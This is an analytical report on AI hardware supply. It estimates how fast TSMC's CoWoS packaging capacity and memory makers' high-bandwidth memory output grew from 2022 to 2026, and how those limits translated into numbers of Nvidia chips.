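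Packaging lines for phone processors were a more useful reserve. SemiAnalysis noted that TSMC had spare capacity in wafer-level fan-out, a packaging method it used mainly for phones. CoWoS shares several steps with this method, including metal plating, wafer thinning and die placement, so TSMC could use some phone-packaging machines for parts of the CoWoS process.

According to Zafar's sources, modified machines let TSMC increase output from its existing CoWoS lines to 15,000 wafers a month, 25 percent above an earlier market estimate of 12,000. The figures come from unnamed suppliers, and the estimates Zafar collected differ widely. TSMC also got interposers from United Microelectronics (UMC), another Taiwanese chipmaker, and backup capacity from the packaging company ASE. According to the same report, companies outside TSMC could raise their packaging output by about 20 percent.

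Each of these measures increased packaging capacity modestly, but the total gain is uncertain because estimates of the starting capacity differ. TSMC's 5 nm lines had far more spare capacity than AI chips needed, so Nvidia could multiply its sales in 2023 without a matching expansion of TSMC's wafer fabs.

### What idle capacity means for the natural experiment

For computing wafers, 2023 mainly shows how fast a chip designer can fill production lines that other customers have left idle. It is weak evidence of how fast TSMC could have built new ones. If phone and PC demand had been strong, Nvidia would have had to outbid other customers for wafers or wait for TSMC to add capacity. The sixfold growth in AI computing power that year is therefore a poor guide to how fast supply can grow when fabs are already full.

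For packaging and memory, growth from the second quarter of 2023 is better evidence of how fast supply could expand than growth from late 2022, which also includes the filling of idle lines. AI demand had used up that slack by the second quarter, so further growth required better use of existing machines, conversions or new equipment.

The downturn may also have slowed the later expansion. In April 2023, TSMC expected capital spending of $32 billion to $36 billion for the year, but by October it had lowered that to about $32 billion, even as AI orders grew. About 10 percent of this was for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Weak sales of other chips left more production lines free for AI chips in 2023, but also gave TSMC a reason to spend cautiously on future capacity. Supply growth in 2023 could therefore understate how fast the industry would expand if suppliers were confident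 of demand, even though it overstates how fast production can rise when factories are already full.

The slack was also specific to the process generation Nvidia had chosen. In April 2023 TSMC could not meet demand for its newer 3 nm process, which it expected to run at full capacity all year, and it was using some of its 5 nm tools to make more 3 nm wafers. If the H100 had been a 3 nm chip, Nvidia would have had to compete with phone makers for computing wafers as well as wait for packaging.

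## How fast did TSMC's packaging capacity grow?

TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging, measured in wafers, grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, according to outside estimates. TSMC doesn't publish this capacity, so either factor could be off by up to about a fifth. The number of chips TSMC could package grew much more slowly in 2025, because Nvidia's B200 takes up almost twice as much room on a packaging wafer as the H100.

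### Estimates for each year

The year-end figures for 2023 to 2025 come from *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, Nenni's December 2024 post on the industry forum SemiWiki. Epoch AI uses the same figures to estimate how much packaging capacity each chip designer took. The best stand-in for the end of 2022 is 8,000 wafers per month, which DigiTimes reported in June 2023 and Tom's Hardware relayed.

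Published figures for 2026 and later differ. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives industry estimates of over 106,000 wafers per month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises an article by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, gives 130,000 by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. The Italian site TecnoAndroid repeats these two numbers from the Taiwanese press, probably from the same article, so it adds little confirmation. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes that figure to "market chatter".

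| Date | Wafers per month | Source | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 8,000 | DigiTimes, in Tom's Hardware | June 2023 |
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Nenni | December 2024 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Nenni | December 2024 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Nenni | December 2024 (forecast) |
| 2026 | over 106,000 | Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI | September 2026 |
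| 2027 | at least 200,000 | Chen | July 2026 |
| 2027 | 227,000 | Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI | September 2026 |

The figure for the end of 2025 began as a forecast, and Epoch AI still uses it. As a partial check, Epoch AI's separate estimates of chip production suggest that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used roughly 55,000 wafers a month in the last quarter of 2025, about 84 percent of the estimated capacity. Capacity therefore can't have been far below 65,000 wafers a month, unless Epoch AI has overestimated how many wafers the chips needed. This check can't show whether capacity was higher than 75,000.

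The two figures for 2026 may differ because 106,000 is the average for the year and 130,000 is the year-end level. Capacity that rises evenly from 70,000 to 130,000 averages 100,000, which is close to 106,000. But 227,000 doesn't work as an average for 2027. Capacity rising evenly from 130,000 would have to reach about 324,000 by the end of the year to average that much, far above the 260,000 reported for 2028. Either 227,000 is a year-end target or the two forecasts conflict.

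### Growth per year

The table below gives growth factors calculated from the midpoint of each year's range. The lowest factor divides the bottom of a year's range by the top of the previous year's, and the highest divides the top of a year's range by the bottom of the previous year's. The 2023 row assumes that capacity was already 8,000 at the end of 2022. If it was lower, growth in 2023 was faster than the table shows.

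| Year | Midpoint factor | Lowest | Highest | Added wafers per month (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.8× | 1.6× | 2.0× | 6,500 |
| 2024 | 2.6× | 2.2× | 3.1× | 23,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9× | 1.6× | 2.1× | 32,500 |
| 2026 (expected) | 1.7× | 1.4× | 2.0× | 48,000 |

The highest and lowest growth factors are possible only if the estimates for the start and end of the year were wrong in opposite directions. For example, capacity tripled in 2024 only if it was at the bottom of the range at the end of 2023 and at the top a year later. If the estimates were consistently too high or too low, capacity would have grown by a factor of between 2.5 and 2.7 in 2024, and the factor for 2025 would still be 1.9.

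Over the two years, capacity grew between 4.1-fold and 5.8-fold, or by an average factor of 2.0 to 2.4 a year. That average is more reliable than the factor for either year, because an error in the end-2024 figure alone would shift growth from one year to the other without changing the total.

TSMC probably added more wafers per month of capacity in 2025 than in 2024, but to a base more than twice as large, so its growth factor fell from 2.6 to 1.9.

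Capacity may have grown faster in the second half of 2023 than in any full year. If it rose from 8,000 in June to 14,500 in December, its ramp rate was about 3.3. But these figures come from two sources that may have counted capacity differently. DigiTimes itself expected 11,000 by the end of 2023, which would be a ramp rate of 1.9. Some of the increase came from modifying existing machines, which TSMC could not repeat indefinitely.

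### How outsiders arrive at the figures

Analysts infer CoWoS capacity largely from equipment orders and conversations with suppliers, and this information can circulate early. TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024), citing the financial news site MoneyDJ, reported in October that TSMC had already given equipment makers its machine requirements for 2026 and placed orders.

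Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cleaning machine can process 1,000 wafers a month and TSMC orders 30 of them. An analyst who hears of the order can infer that TSMC plans to add capacity for 30,000 wafers a month. But the estimate will be wrong if the machines arrive late, take longer than expected to install, or are used for a different packaging method.

Another estimate, based on floor space, has a similar weakness. Nenni's post estimates that TSMC's new plant in Tainan has room for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers per month, but adds that TSMC was unlikely to use all of that space for CoWoS.

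Reports also differ in what they count. TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025) gives 75,000 for TSMC alone and notes that including its packaging partners could raise the total. Some figures refer to a year-end level and others to "2026" or "next year". Many articles repeat one another, so ten reports of the same number may come from one supplier.

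### What TSMC has said

TSMC said at its European symposium in May 2024 that CoWoS capacity would grow by over 60 percent a year until at least 2026. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*, calculated that this would more than quadruple capacity from its 2023 level. TrendForce's account of a TSMC executive's talk gives the same rate but starts the period in 2022.

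TSMC later gave both a lower and a higher rate. In January 2025, TrendForce quoted Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, as projecting growth of over 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2026. In May 2026, TSMC's presentation for its Taiwan symposium put growth at more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Focus Taiwan attributes the 80 percent figure to B. Z. Tien, a TSMC vice president, who applied it to CoWoS and SoIC, which is TSMC's method of stacking dies.

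The table compares these rates with the outside estimates, assuming a capacity of 8,000 wafers per month in 2022.

| TSMC's stated rate | Total growth | Implied capacity in the final year | Outside estimates for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% a year, 2022–2026 | over 5.1× | over 40,500 | 106,000–130,000 |
| Over 60% a year, 2022–2026 | over 6.6× | over 52,000 | 106,000–130,000 |
| Over 80% a year, 2022–2027 | over 18.9× | over 151,000 | 200,000–227,000 |

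The outside estimates are consistent with all three statements, because each statement gives only a minimum. The first two minimums are so low that they are almost useless as forecasts, as TSMC's own remarks show. According to TrendForce, TSMC said on its October 2024 earnings call that capacity would double in 2024 and again in 2025, a fourfold increase. If capacity grew only 5.1-fold from 2022 to 2026, growth in 2023 and 2026 combined would then be just 27 percent.

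The 80 percent rate helps limit the uncertainty about 2022. If TSMC reaches between 200,000 and 227,000 wafers per month in 2027, growth of more than 80 percent a year means its 2022 capacity was less than about 10,600 to 12,000, which is consistent with the stand-in of 8,000.

In August 2026, He said that TSMC had nearly doubled CoWoS capacity each year for three years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). This statement is more useful because it describes growth that had mostly already happened and gives a typical rate instead of a minimum. If he meant 2023 to 2025, capacity grew from 8,000 to a little under 64,000. If he meant 2024 to 2026, it grew from 14,500 to a little under 116,000. Both results are close to the outside estimates, so those estimates of the overall pace are unlikely to be badly wrong.

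### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts from mid-2023 were far too low. DigiTimes's sources expected TSMC to reach about 20,000 wafers per month by the end of 2024, but the later estimate is 75 to 100 percent higher. TSMC's July 2023 guidance, which Counterpoint Research reported as a doubling of capacity by the end of 2024, was also too low.

Late in 2023 the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported that TSMC had raised its target for 2024 by 20 percent to 35,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Boosts CoWoS Production 20% to Meet Surging Demand*. The previous target must have been about 29,000. Expected capacity for the end of 2024 had risen by three-quarters in about half a year, and the 35,000 figure turned out to be roughly correct.

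Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 disagreed much more. In August 2024, Chen and Shen's *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* reported that growth would slow sharply the year after. Wccftech reported a target of 90,000 by the end of 2025 and 130,000 in 2026, while TrendForce cited institutional investors who expected 70,000 and 90,000. In early 2025, SemiMedia's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 75,000 wafers/month by end-2025* reported that capacity might not double again, to 150,000, until 2028 or 2029.

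| Forecast from | Capacity in 2025 | Capacity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Shen, August 2024 | 60,000 | 70,000–80,000 |
| TrendForce, October 2024 | 80,000 | 100,000–120,000, possibly 140,000–150,000 |
| Wccftech, late 2024 | 90,000 | 130,000 |
| TrendForce, late 2024 | 70,000 | 90,000 |
| TrendForce, January 2025 | 75,000 | – |
| SemiMedia, February 2025 | 75,000–80,000 | – |
| Estimates in use in autumn 2026 | 65,000–75,000 | 106,000–130,000 |

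Nenni's December 2024 forecast for TSMC's 2025 capacity was 6 to 19 percent below the other forecast of 80,000. Because both figures are forecasts, the gap mostly shows that forecasters disagreed. He's remark gives some independent support for a shortfall, because nearly doubling a base of 35,000 to 40,000 gives a little under 70,000 to 80,000. TSMC probably missed the 80,000 forecast, but only by a little.

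Forecasts made in 2023 were wrong mainly because TSMC changed its plans. Because tools took only three to six months to arrive, the company could revise its orders several times in the 18 months before the end of 2024. Its plans were still changing quickly in 2026. Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said that by July the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated, according to Tom's Hardware. His figure covers TSMC's equipment in general, not only packaging tools.

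The forecasts for 2027 are at least as uncertain. Chen reported in July 2026 that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them, and that delivery took at least seven to nine months. The figure of 200,000 wafers therefore came before suppliers knew which machines they would make.

### From packaging wafers to chips

An interposer's size largely determines how many packages fit on a wafer. Chipmakers measure that size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, which is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*.

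TSMC packaged the H100 with CoWoS-S, in which the interposer is a single piece of silicon that is difficult to make much larger than a few reticles. The B200 uses CoWoS-L, which TSMC's annual report for 2022 describes as an organic interposer with several small pieces of silicon embedded in it. The silicon carries the densest wiring and the organic material fills the rest, so the interposer can be larger.

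Epoch AI estimates the size of an interposer by adding up the areas of the parts on it, counting each memory stack as 11 by 11 mm. An H100 has a computing die of 814 square millimetres and six sites for memory, which add up to 1,540 square millimetres. A B200 has two computing dies and eight memory stacks. If each die is as large as the H100's, the total is about 2,600 square millimetres.

The calculation below adds 10 percent for gaps and margins. It then fits square interposers in a straight grid on a 300 mm wafer, leaving 3 mm unused at the edge.

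| Chip | Interposer (mm²) | Size in reticles | Packages per wafer | Computing dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,690 | 2.0 | 29 | 29 |
| B200 | 2,860 | 3.3 | 16 | 32 |

If we allow 20 percent for gaps, the counts fall to 26 H100s and 13 B200s per wafer. Either way, a wafer yields about half as many B200s as H100s. Real interposers aren't exactly square, so the counts could be off by a few packages.

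Nvidia's sales provide a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that the company used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000. Nvidia sold about 3.8 million AI chips that year, or about 20 per wafer. The number packaged per wafer was higher, because wafers that TSMC processed late in the year went into chips sold in 2025. Some of those wafers also carried the larger B200s. The result should therefore fall between 16 and 29.

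CoWoS-L also had a lower yield at first, meaning fewer packages survived assembly. Epoch AI puts the yield of CoWoS-S at 95 to 99 percent. The early problems with CoWoS-L ended by late 2024 after a change to one of the patterned masks. Its yields improved further in 2025, although Epoch AI still assumes they were lower than for CoWoS-S. By August 2026, He was reporting yields above 98 percent for packages even larger than the B200.

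Yield affected the number of chips much less than interposer size did. A fall in yield from 97 to 90 percent reduces output by about 7 percent, while the larger interposer reduces it by nearly half. But each failed B200 package wastes two computing dies and eight memory stacks, compared with one die and usually five working stacks in an H100.

If capacity rose evenly between the year-end midpoints, TSMC could have packaged about 312,000 wafers in 2024 and 645,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's share imply about 350,000 in 2024 and the same number in 2025. The table uses the lower estimate for 2024 and shows how many chips TSMC could have packaged if it had made only one kind. The 97 percent yield for the H100 is the middle of Epoch AI's range, and the 90 percent yield for the B200 is only illustrative.

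| Chip | 2024 capacity (312,000 wafers) | 2025 capacity (645,000 wafers) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, at 97% yield | 8.8 million | 18.1 million |
| B200, at 90% yield | 4.5 million | 9.3 million |

If TSMC had packaged only H100s in 2024 and only B200s in 2025, the number of packages would have risen 6 percent, from 8.8 million to 9.3 million, even though wafer capacity doubled. The actual shift was more gradual, because TSMC packaged both generations in both years, along with chips for other customers. Still, the shift to B200s helps explain why Nvidia's package sales rose only 25 percent in the first nine months of 2025.

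Packaging capacity tracks the number of computing dies much better than the number of packages. One packaging wafer holds 29 H100 dies or 32 B200 dies, so the number of wafers needed per die hardly changed. Nvidia's use of packaging wafers doubled from 187,000 in 2024 to 377,000 in 2025, and the number of dies it sold also doubled in the first nine months of 2025. These figures agree partly because Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's wafer use from the same sales estimates.

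A B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, but a packaging wafer of B200s provides only about 30 percent more computing power than a wafer of H100s (36 H100-equivalents versus 28, with the yields above). If the gaps between the parts are wider, the gain is about 16 percent. Most of the additional computing power that TSMC could package in 2025 therefore had to come from additional wafers.

Wafer capacity also doesn't account for testing. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper chip, so a shortage of test equipment could still limit output even if a packaging line doubled the number of wafers it processed.

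Wafer counts will become harder to interpret as packages grow. TSMC (2026) was producing 5.5-reticle interposers in April 2026, and about nine fit on a wafer if they are square. It plans to produce 14-reticle interposers in 2028, each with around 10 large computing dies and 20 memory stacks. Only two square interposers of that size fit on a round wafer, which wastes much of its area. A wafer then carries about 20 computing dies, compared with 32 in packages like the B200. Before yield losses, the reported 260,000 wafers per month for 2028 could carry 8.3 million computing dies a month in B200-style packages, but only 5.2 million in the largest ones.

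## How fast did the output of high-bandwidth memory grow?

Memory makers' annual output of high-bandwidth memory, measured in gigabytes, grew between 8-fold and 13-fold from 2022 to 2025, multiplying by 2.0 to 2.4 each year. Almost all the volume figures behind this range are estimates or forecasts by one market-research firm, TrendForce. The number of AI chips this memory could supply rose much more slowly, because the memory per chip also grew, from 80 gigabytes in an H100 to 288 in a B300.

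### Why HBM uses so much silicon

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. Making it takes nearly 20 more manufacturing steps than making ordinary DRAM, according to Tech Times (2026). These include making through-silicon vias (TSVs), the insulated, copper-filled holes that carry signals between dies. The maker thins the wafer to between 50 and 100 microns, tests the dies and joins the good ones in stacks. HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips, has eight or twelve dies per stack, and its successor, HBM4, has up to sixteen.

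Taller stacks are harder to make because one bad joint can ruin all the dies. If each added die had a 2 percent chance of spoiling the stack, 85 percent of eight-die stacks would work (0.98 to the eighth power), compared with 78 percent of twelve-die stacks.

The TSVs also take up room that could hold memory cells, so an HBM die is larger than an ordinary die of the same capacity. TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) puts the extra area at 60 percent and the yield at 50 to 60 percent. If we assume a 90 percent yield for ordinary DRAM, a working gigabyte of HBM takes about 2.6 times as much wafer area (1.6 × 0.9 / 0.55).

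Estimates of this ratio vary. Wu's figures from two months earlier, a die 35 to 45 percent larger and a yield 20 to 30 percent lower, imply a ratio of 1.7 to 2.1. S&P Global (2026) reported in June that, according to a Micron executive, HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the ratio is rising. Wu compared dies made on the same process, but a maker's ordinary DRAM may use a newer, denser one, which could explain part of the gap. Threefold is a fair rule of thumb for recent HBM but may be too high for the HBM3 in the first H100s.

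Because so many dies fail, better yields can add a lot of supply. A maker that raises its yield from 50 to 60 percent gets a fifth more memory from the same wafers.

### The market in dollars

Micron has put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI uses Micron's totals as anchors and estimates the quarters in between from company disclosures, dividing one maker's HBM revenue by Counterpoint Research's estimate of that maker's market share.

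SK Hynix said HBM made up 40 percent of its DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024. TrendForce puts the company's DRAM revenue for that quarter at $10.46 billion, so HBM brought in about $4.2 billion. Epoch AI's total of $7.5 billion in HBM revenue for the quarter corresponds to a market share of about 56 percent for SK Hynix. If the true share were five points higher, the total would be $6.9 billion, and if it were five points lower, $8.2 billion. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its total for any single quarter.

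| Quarter | 2024 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | 6.5 | 2.6× |
| Second | 3.5 | 7.9 | 2.3× |
| Third | 4.9 | 9.5 | 1.9× |
| Fourth | 7.5 | 11.2 | 1.5× |
| Year | 18.4 | 35.1 | 1.9× |

The market grew about 4.5-fold between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, a ramp rate of 2.4. Year-over-year growth slowed at every step, but the last figure exaggerates the slowdown because Chinese buyers had raised sales at the end of 2024 by stocking up before American export controls.

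### Growth in gigabytes

In June 2023, TrendForce's *AI and HPC Demand Set to Boost HBM Volume by Almost 60%* (2023) forecast that demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would reach 290 million gigabytes that year. Its *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (2024) forecast growth of nearly 200 percent in 2024, almost a tripling. Its *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) projected growth of over 130 percent in 2025 and over 70 percent in 2026. The last column below compounds these rates from the 2023 figure, the only volume TrendForce gives in gigabytes.

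| Year | Growth in demand | Date of estimate | Gigabytes (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | about 180 |
| 2023 | almost 60% | June 2023 | 290 |
| 2024 | near 200% | May 2024 | about 870 |
| 2025 | over 130% | October 2025 | about 2,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | over 70% | October 2025 | about 3,400 |

The figure for 2024 could be too low. In March of that year, Wu estimated that the supply of HBM bits would grow by 260 percent, or 3.6-fold. Using that rate instead raises the 2026 figure to about 4.1 billion gigabytes. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) gives a direct forecast for 2026 of more than 30 billion gigabits. Thirty billion gigabits is 3.75 billion gigabytes, which falls between the two 2026 figures. This agreement shows that TrendForce's figures are consistent with one another, but they could still be wrong.

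In May 2024, TrendForce expected HBM's share of all DRAM bits to rise from 2 percent in 2023 to 5 percent in 2024 and over 10 percent in 2025. Unless total DRAM output shrank, these figures give rough lower limits on the growth of HBM output of 2.5-fold in 2024 and twofold in 2025.

Forecasters in 2023 were as far off about HBM as they were about CoWoS. In June 2023 TrendForce expected HBM volume to grow 30 percent in 2024. Later that year it raised the figure to 105 percent, according to I-Connect007's *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%*. In the later forecast, TrendForce estimated that adding TSV lines would take 9 to 12 months, including delivery and testing of the equipment, and expected most of the new capacity by the second quarter of 2024. Memory makers must therefore have ordered much of the equipment between the spring and autumn of 2023, about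 when TSMC was deciding to expand its packaging lines. Packaging tools arrived sooner, so TSMC could revise its plans later than the memory makers could.

Wafer capacity grew much less than output in 2025. Wu expected the industry's TSV capacity to reach about 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, or 14 percent of all DRAM capacity. According to TrendForce's *HBM3e 12-Hi Faces Yield Learning Curve and Customer Validation Challenges* (2024), Samsung planned to go from 120,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 170,000 a year later, and SK Hynix planned to add 25 percent. If SK Hynix started from Wu's figure of 120,000, the two makers planned to increase their combined capacity by a third, from 240,000 to 320,000.

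Annual output can grow faster than that, because lines that opened during 2024 ran for all of 2025. Suppose the two makers' combined capacity had risen evenly from 120,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024, an invented figure. Average capacity would then have grown by 56 percent, from 180,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. If yield had also improved from 50 to 60 percent, output would have grown 1.9-fold.

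### Volume, price and product mix in 2025

The dollar and gigabyte figures for 2025 seem inconsistent. If the market grew 1.9-fold in dollars and 2.3-fold in gigabytes, the average price per gigabyte fell by about 15 percent. But TrendForce reported that HBM3E prices rose 5 to 10 percent that year. Buyers were also moving from older generations to HBM3E, which had launched at a premium of about 20 percent, and this should have raised the average price further.

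The dollar value of high-bandwidth memory output grew 1.9-fold, but prices rose 5 to 10 percent, so volume grew at most about 1.8-fold. If the shift to HBM3E raised the average price by another 10 percent, volume grew about 1.6-fold.

A likely explanation is that TrendForce's 130 percent describes growth in the memory that AI chips needed, while the market total covers everything the makers sold. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American chip designers spent $12.1 billion on HBM in 2024 and $31.5 billion in 2025, 2.6 times as much. After adjusting for higher prices, that is about 2.4 times as many gigabytes, close to TrendForce's figure. These designers' use could grow faster than production because their share of the world's HBM rose in 2025. Output therefore probably grew by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 that year, and the 2.3 in the table is better read as an upper limit.

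Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped grew even faster, by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. Bandwidth is the rate at which the chips can move data to and from HBM. Newer stacks move data faster, so bandwidth overstates the growth in memory production, much as H100-equivalents overstate the growth in silicon.

### SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung

SK Hynix led throughout the period. The company said HBM rose from roughly 30 percent of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 to 40 percent in the fourth. Its DRAM revenue also grew 16.9 percent in the fourth quarter, so its HBM revenue rose by more than half, from about $2.7 billion to $4.2 billion.

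Micron started later and from a much smaller base. It reported that its HBM revenue was over $1 billion in the quarter that ended in early 2025, grew nearly 50 percent in the next quarter, and reached nearly $2 billion in the quarter after that. In mid-2025, Micron expected its share of the HBM market to match its share of the whole DRAM market in the second half of the year, according to Creative Strategies' *Micron Q3* (2025).

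Samsung set the same goal and said it reached it only in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research figures cited by Tech Times put SK Hynix's share of the HBM market at 58 percent in the first quarter of that year, and Samsung's and Micron's at about 21 percent each. Samsung's share was smaller than SK Hynix's even though its planned TSV capacity was larger.

### How qualification held Samsung back

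Before a chip designer buys a new kind of memory, it tests samples in its own products, which the industry calls qualification or validation. Designers are strict because a weak stack can ruin a whole package, including the computing die. A designer's chips cannot use a maker's stacks until that maker passes. Suppose three makers could deliver 500,000, 400,000 and 100,000 stacks a month, and the second has not qualified with Nvidia. Nvidia could then obtain at most 600,000 stacks a month, and extra machines at the second maker would not increase its supply until that maker qualified.

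In May 2024 TrendForce reported that not all the major suppliers had qualified for HBM3E. By the end of September SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung had all submitted samples of the twelve-die version. TrendForce expected SK Hynix and Micron to finish validation by the end of the year and reported that Samsung was behind. Samsung began large HBM shipments only toward the end of 2024. On 30 October 2025 TrendForce reported that Samsung had completed HBM3E qualification, at most ten months after the date it had expected for the other two. According to a summary of TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM*, Samsung's first shipments after qualifying with Nvidia were limited.

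The delay probably reduced the industry's HBM3E output substantially, but the loss is hard to measure. TrendForce had warned in September 2024 that Samsung's expansion to 170,000 wafers a month depended on validation, so Samsung may never have built all of that capacity. A failed HBM3E test also did not leave Samsung's existing lines idle, because it could still sell older generations to other customers, including Chinese buyers until the export controls of December 2024.

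Qualification also overlaps with the usual work of improving yields. TrendForce found that makers had needed at least two quarters to reach stable yields with HBM3 and with the eight-die version of HBM3E. A maker that fails a qualification test and changes its design may have to repeat part of that work. Spending more on equipment does not remove either delay.

Samsung began mass production of HBM4 in early 2026, according to TrendForce's *2Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026), so it did not fall behind as it had before. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin platform that March.

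### How many chips the memory could supply

The table divides TrendForce's HBM volumes by the memory on each of Nvidia's main chips. This gives the number of each chip that could be built if AI chip makers used all the HBM, built only that model, and had no package failures. If output grew only 1.8-fold in 2025, the figures in the last column would be about a fifth lower.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Memory per computing die (GB) | Chips from 2024 output (millions) | Chips from 2025 output (millions) |
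|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 80 | 10.9 | 25.0 |
| H200 | 141 | 141 | 6.2 | 14.2 |
| B200 | 192 | 96 | 4.5 | 10.4 |
| B300 | 288 | 144 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

If Nvidia and its competitors had built only H100s in 2024 and only B300s in 2025, chip output would have fallen by more than a third, from 10.9 million to 6.9 million, even with 2.3 times as much memory available. The number of computing dies would have risen by about a quarter, because each B300 contains two.

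Much of the extra demand came from upgrades within a generation. The H200 has the same computing die as the H100 but more and faster memory. Epoch AI assumes that H200s made up about 5 percent of Nvidia's H100 and H200 shipments in the second quarter of 2024 and 85 percent in the first quarter of 2025. At those shares, the average memory per chip rose from 83 to 132 gigabytes in nine months. Similarly, the B300 has 50 percent more memory than the B200, and by the last quarter of 2025 it accounted for 63 percent of Nvidia's unit sales.

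The B200, by contrast, counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents and has 2.4 times the H100's memory, so memory per unit of computing power hardly changed between the two. Chip designers can therefore save HBM by choosing a model with less memory, though it will perform somewhat worse on work that needs a lot of memory. This lets them build more chips during an HBM shortage, an option they don't have when computing dies run short.

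HBM has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for 55 percent of the four designers' component spending in 2024 and 60 percent in 2025. The quarterly share rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. Even so, components cost far less than the finished chip. Epoch AI estimates that an H200's components cost about $3,480, whereas the H100 sold for $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023. Doubling the price of memory would add less than $3,480 to the cost of an H200, so higher HBM prices alone are unlikely to reduce orders much.

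### The shortage in 2026

In October 2025 TrendForce expected downward pressure on HBM3E prices in 2026 because buyers would have three qualified suppliers. By June 2026 it was reporting that HBM3E contract prices were rising and that it had repeatedly raised its shipment forecasts. Demand had grown too much for a third supplier to end the shortage.

Micron had allocated all of its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025. The table shows what the HBM makers said in the autumn of 2026. Its sources are Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026); *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망* (2026), 이's Korean account of Samsung's earnings call; and *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点* (2026), 鲍's Chinese account of Micron's.

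| Maker | Already sold or committed | Expected shortage |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Over half of all memory capacity for 2027 and 2028 | Through 2030 |
| Samsung | All HBM for 2027 | Still tight in 2028 |
| Micron | Most HBM for 2027, and over 75% of all 2027 output | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026, with no end in sight |

The forecasts of a shortage cover memory in general, not HBM alone. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history, according to TechCentral (2026).

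Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, since worried buyers sign earlier and pay more, so their contracts are stronger evidence than their forecasts. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 major customers that typically run for five years. Micron's customers have committed $32 billion, most of it in cash deposits, under contracts that oblige them to pay whether or not they take the memory. Buyers who were only hoarding would be less likely to accept such terms.

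Investors are less certain that demand will last. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly on fears that AI spending would slow (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The bank UBS, which does not sell memory, expected DRAM to stay in short supply until at least the second quarter of 2028, two years or more before the end of SK Hynix's forecast.

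Newer generations of HBM make it harder for supply to catch up with demand. Samsung expects its next HBM dies to be larger, and Micron said HBM4 and its successor, HBM4E, use more wafer capacity, according to UDN's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺 客戶長約卡位、銅鑼廠明年出貨* (2026). Makers can shift more of their existing DRAM wafers to HBM, but conventional DRAM is also scarce and has become more profitable. Micron said higher HBM prices in 2027 would narrow the gap between its profit margins on HBM and conventional DRAM.

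SK Hynix used roughly 30 percent of its DRAM wafers for HBM in mid-2026, and analysts expected that share to reach nearly 40 percent by 2027. Without new factories, the shift would give the company about a third more HBM wafers, but a smaller increase in gigabytes if each gigabyte takes up more silicon. Growth of 70 percent a year would have to come largely from new factories. Samsung's memory executive Kim Jae-june said that extra investment in 2027 would add little to output even in 2028.

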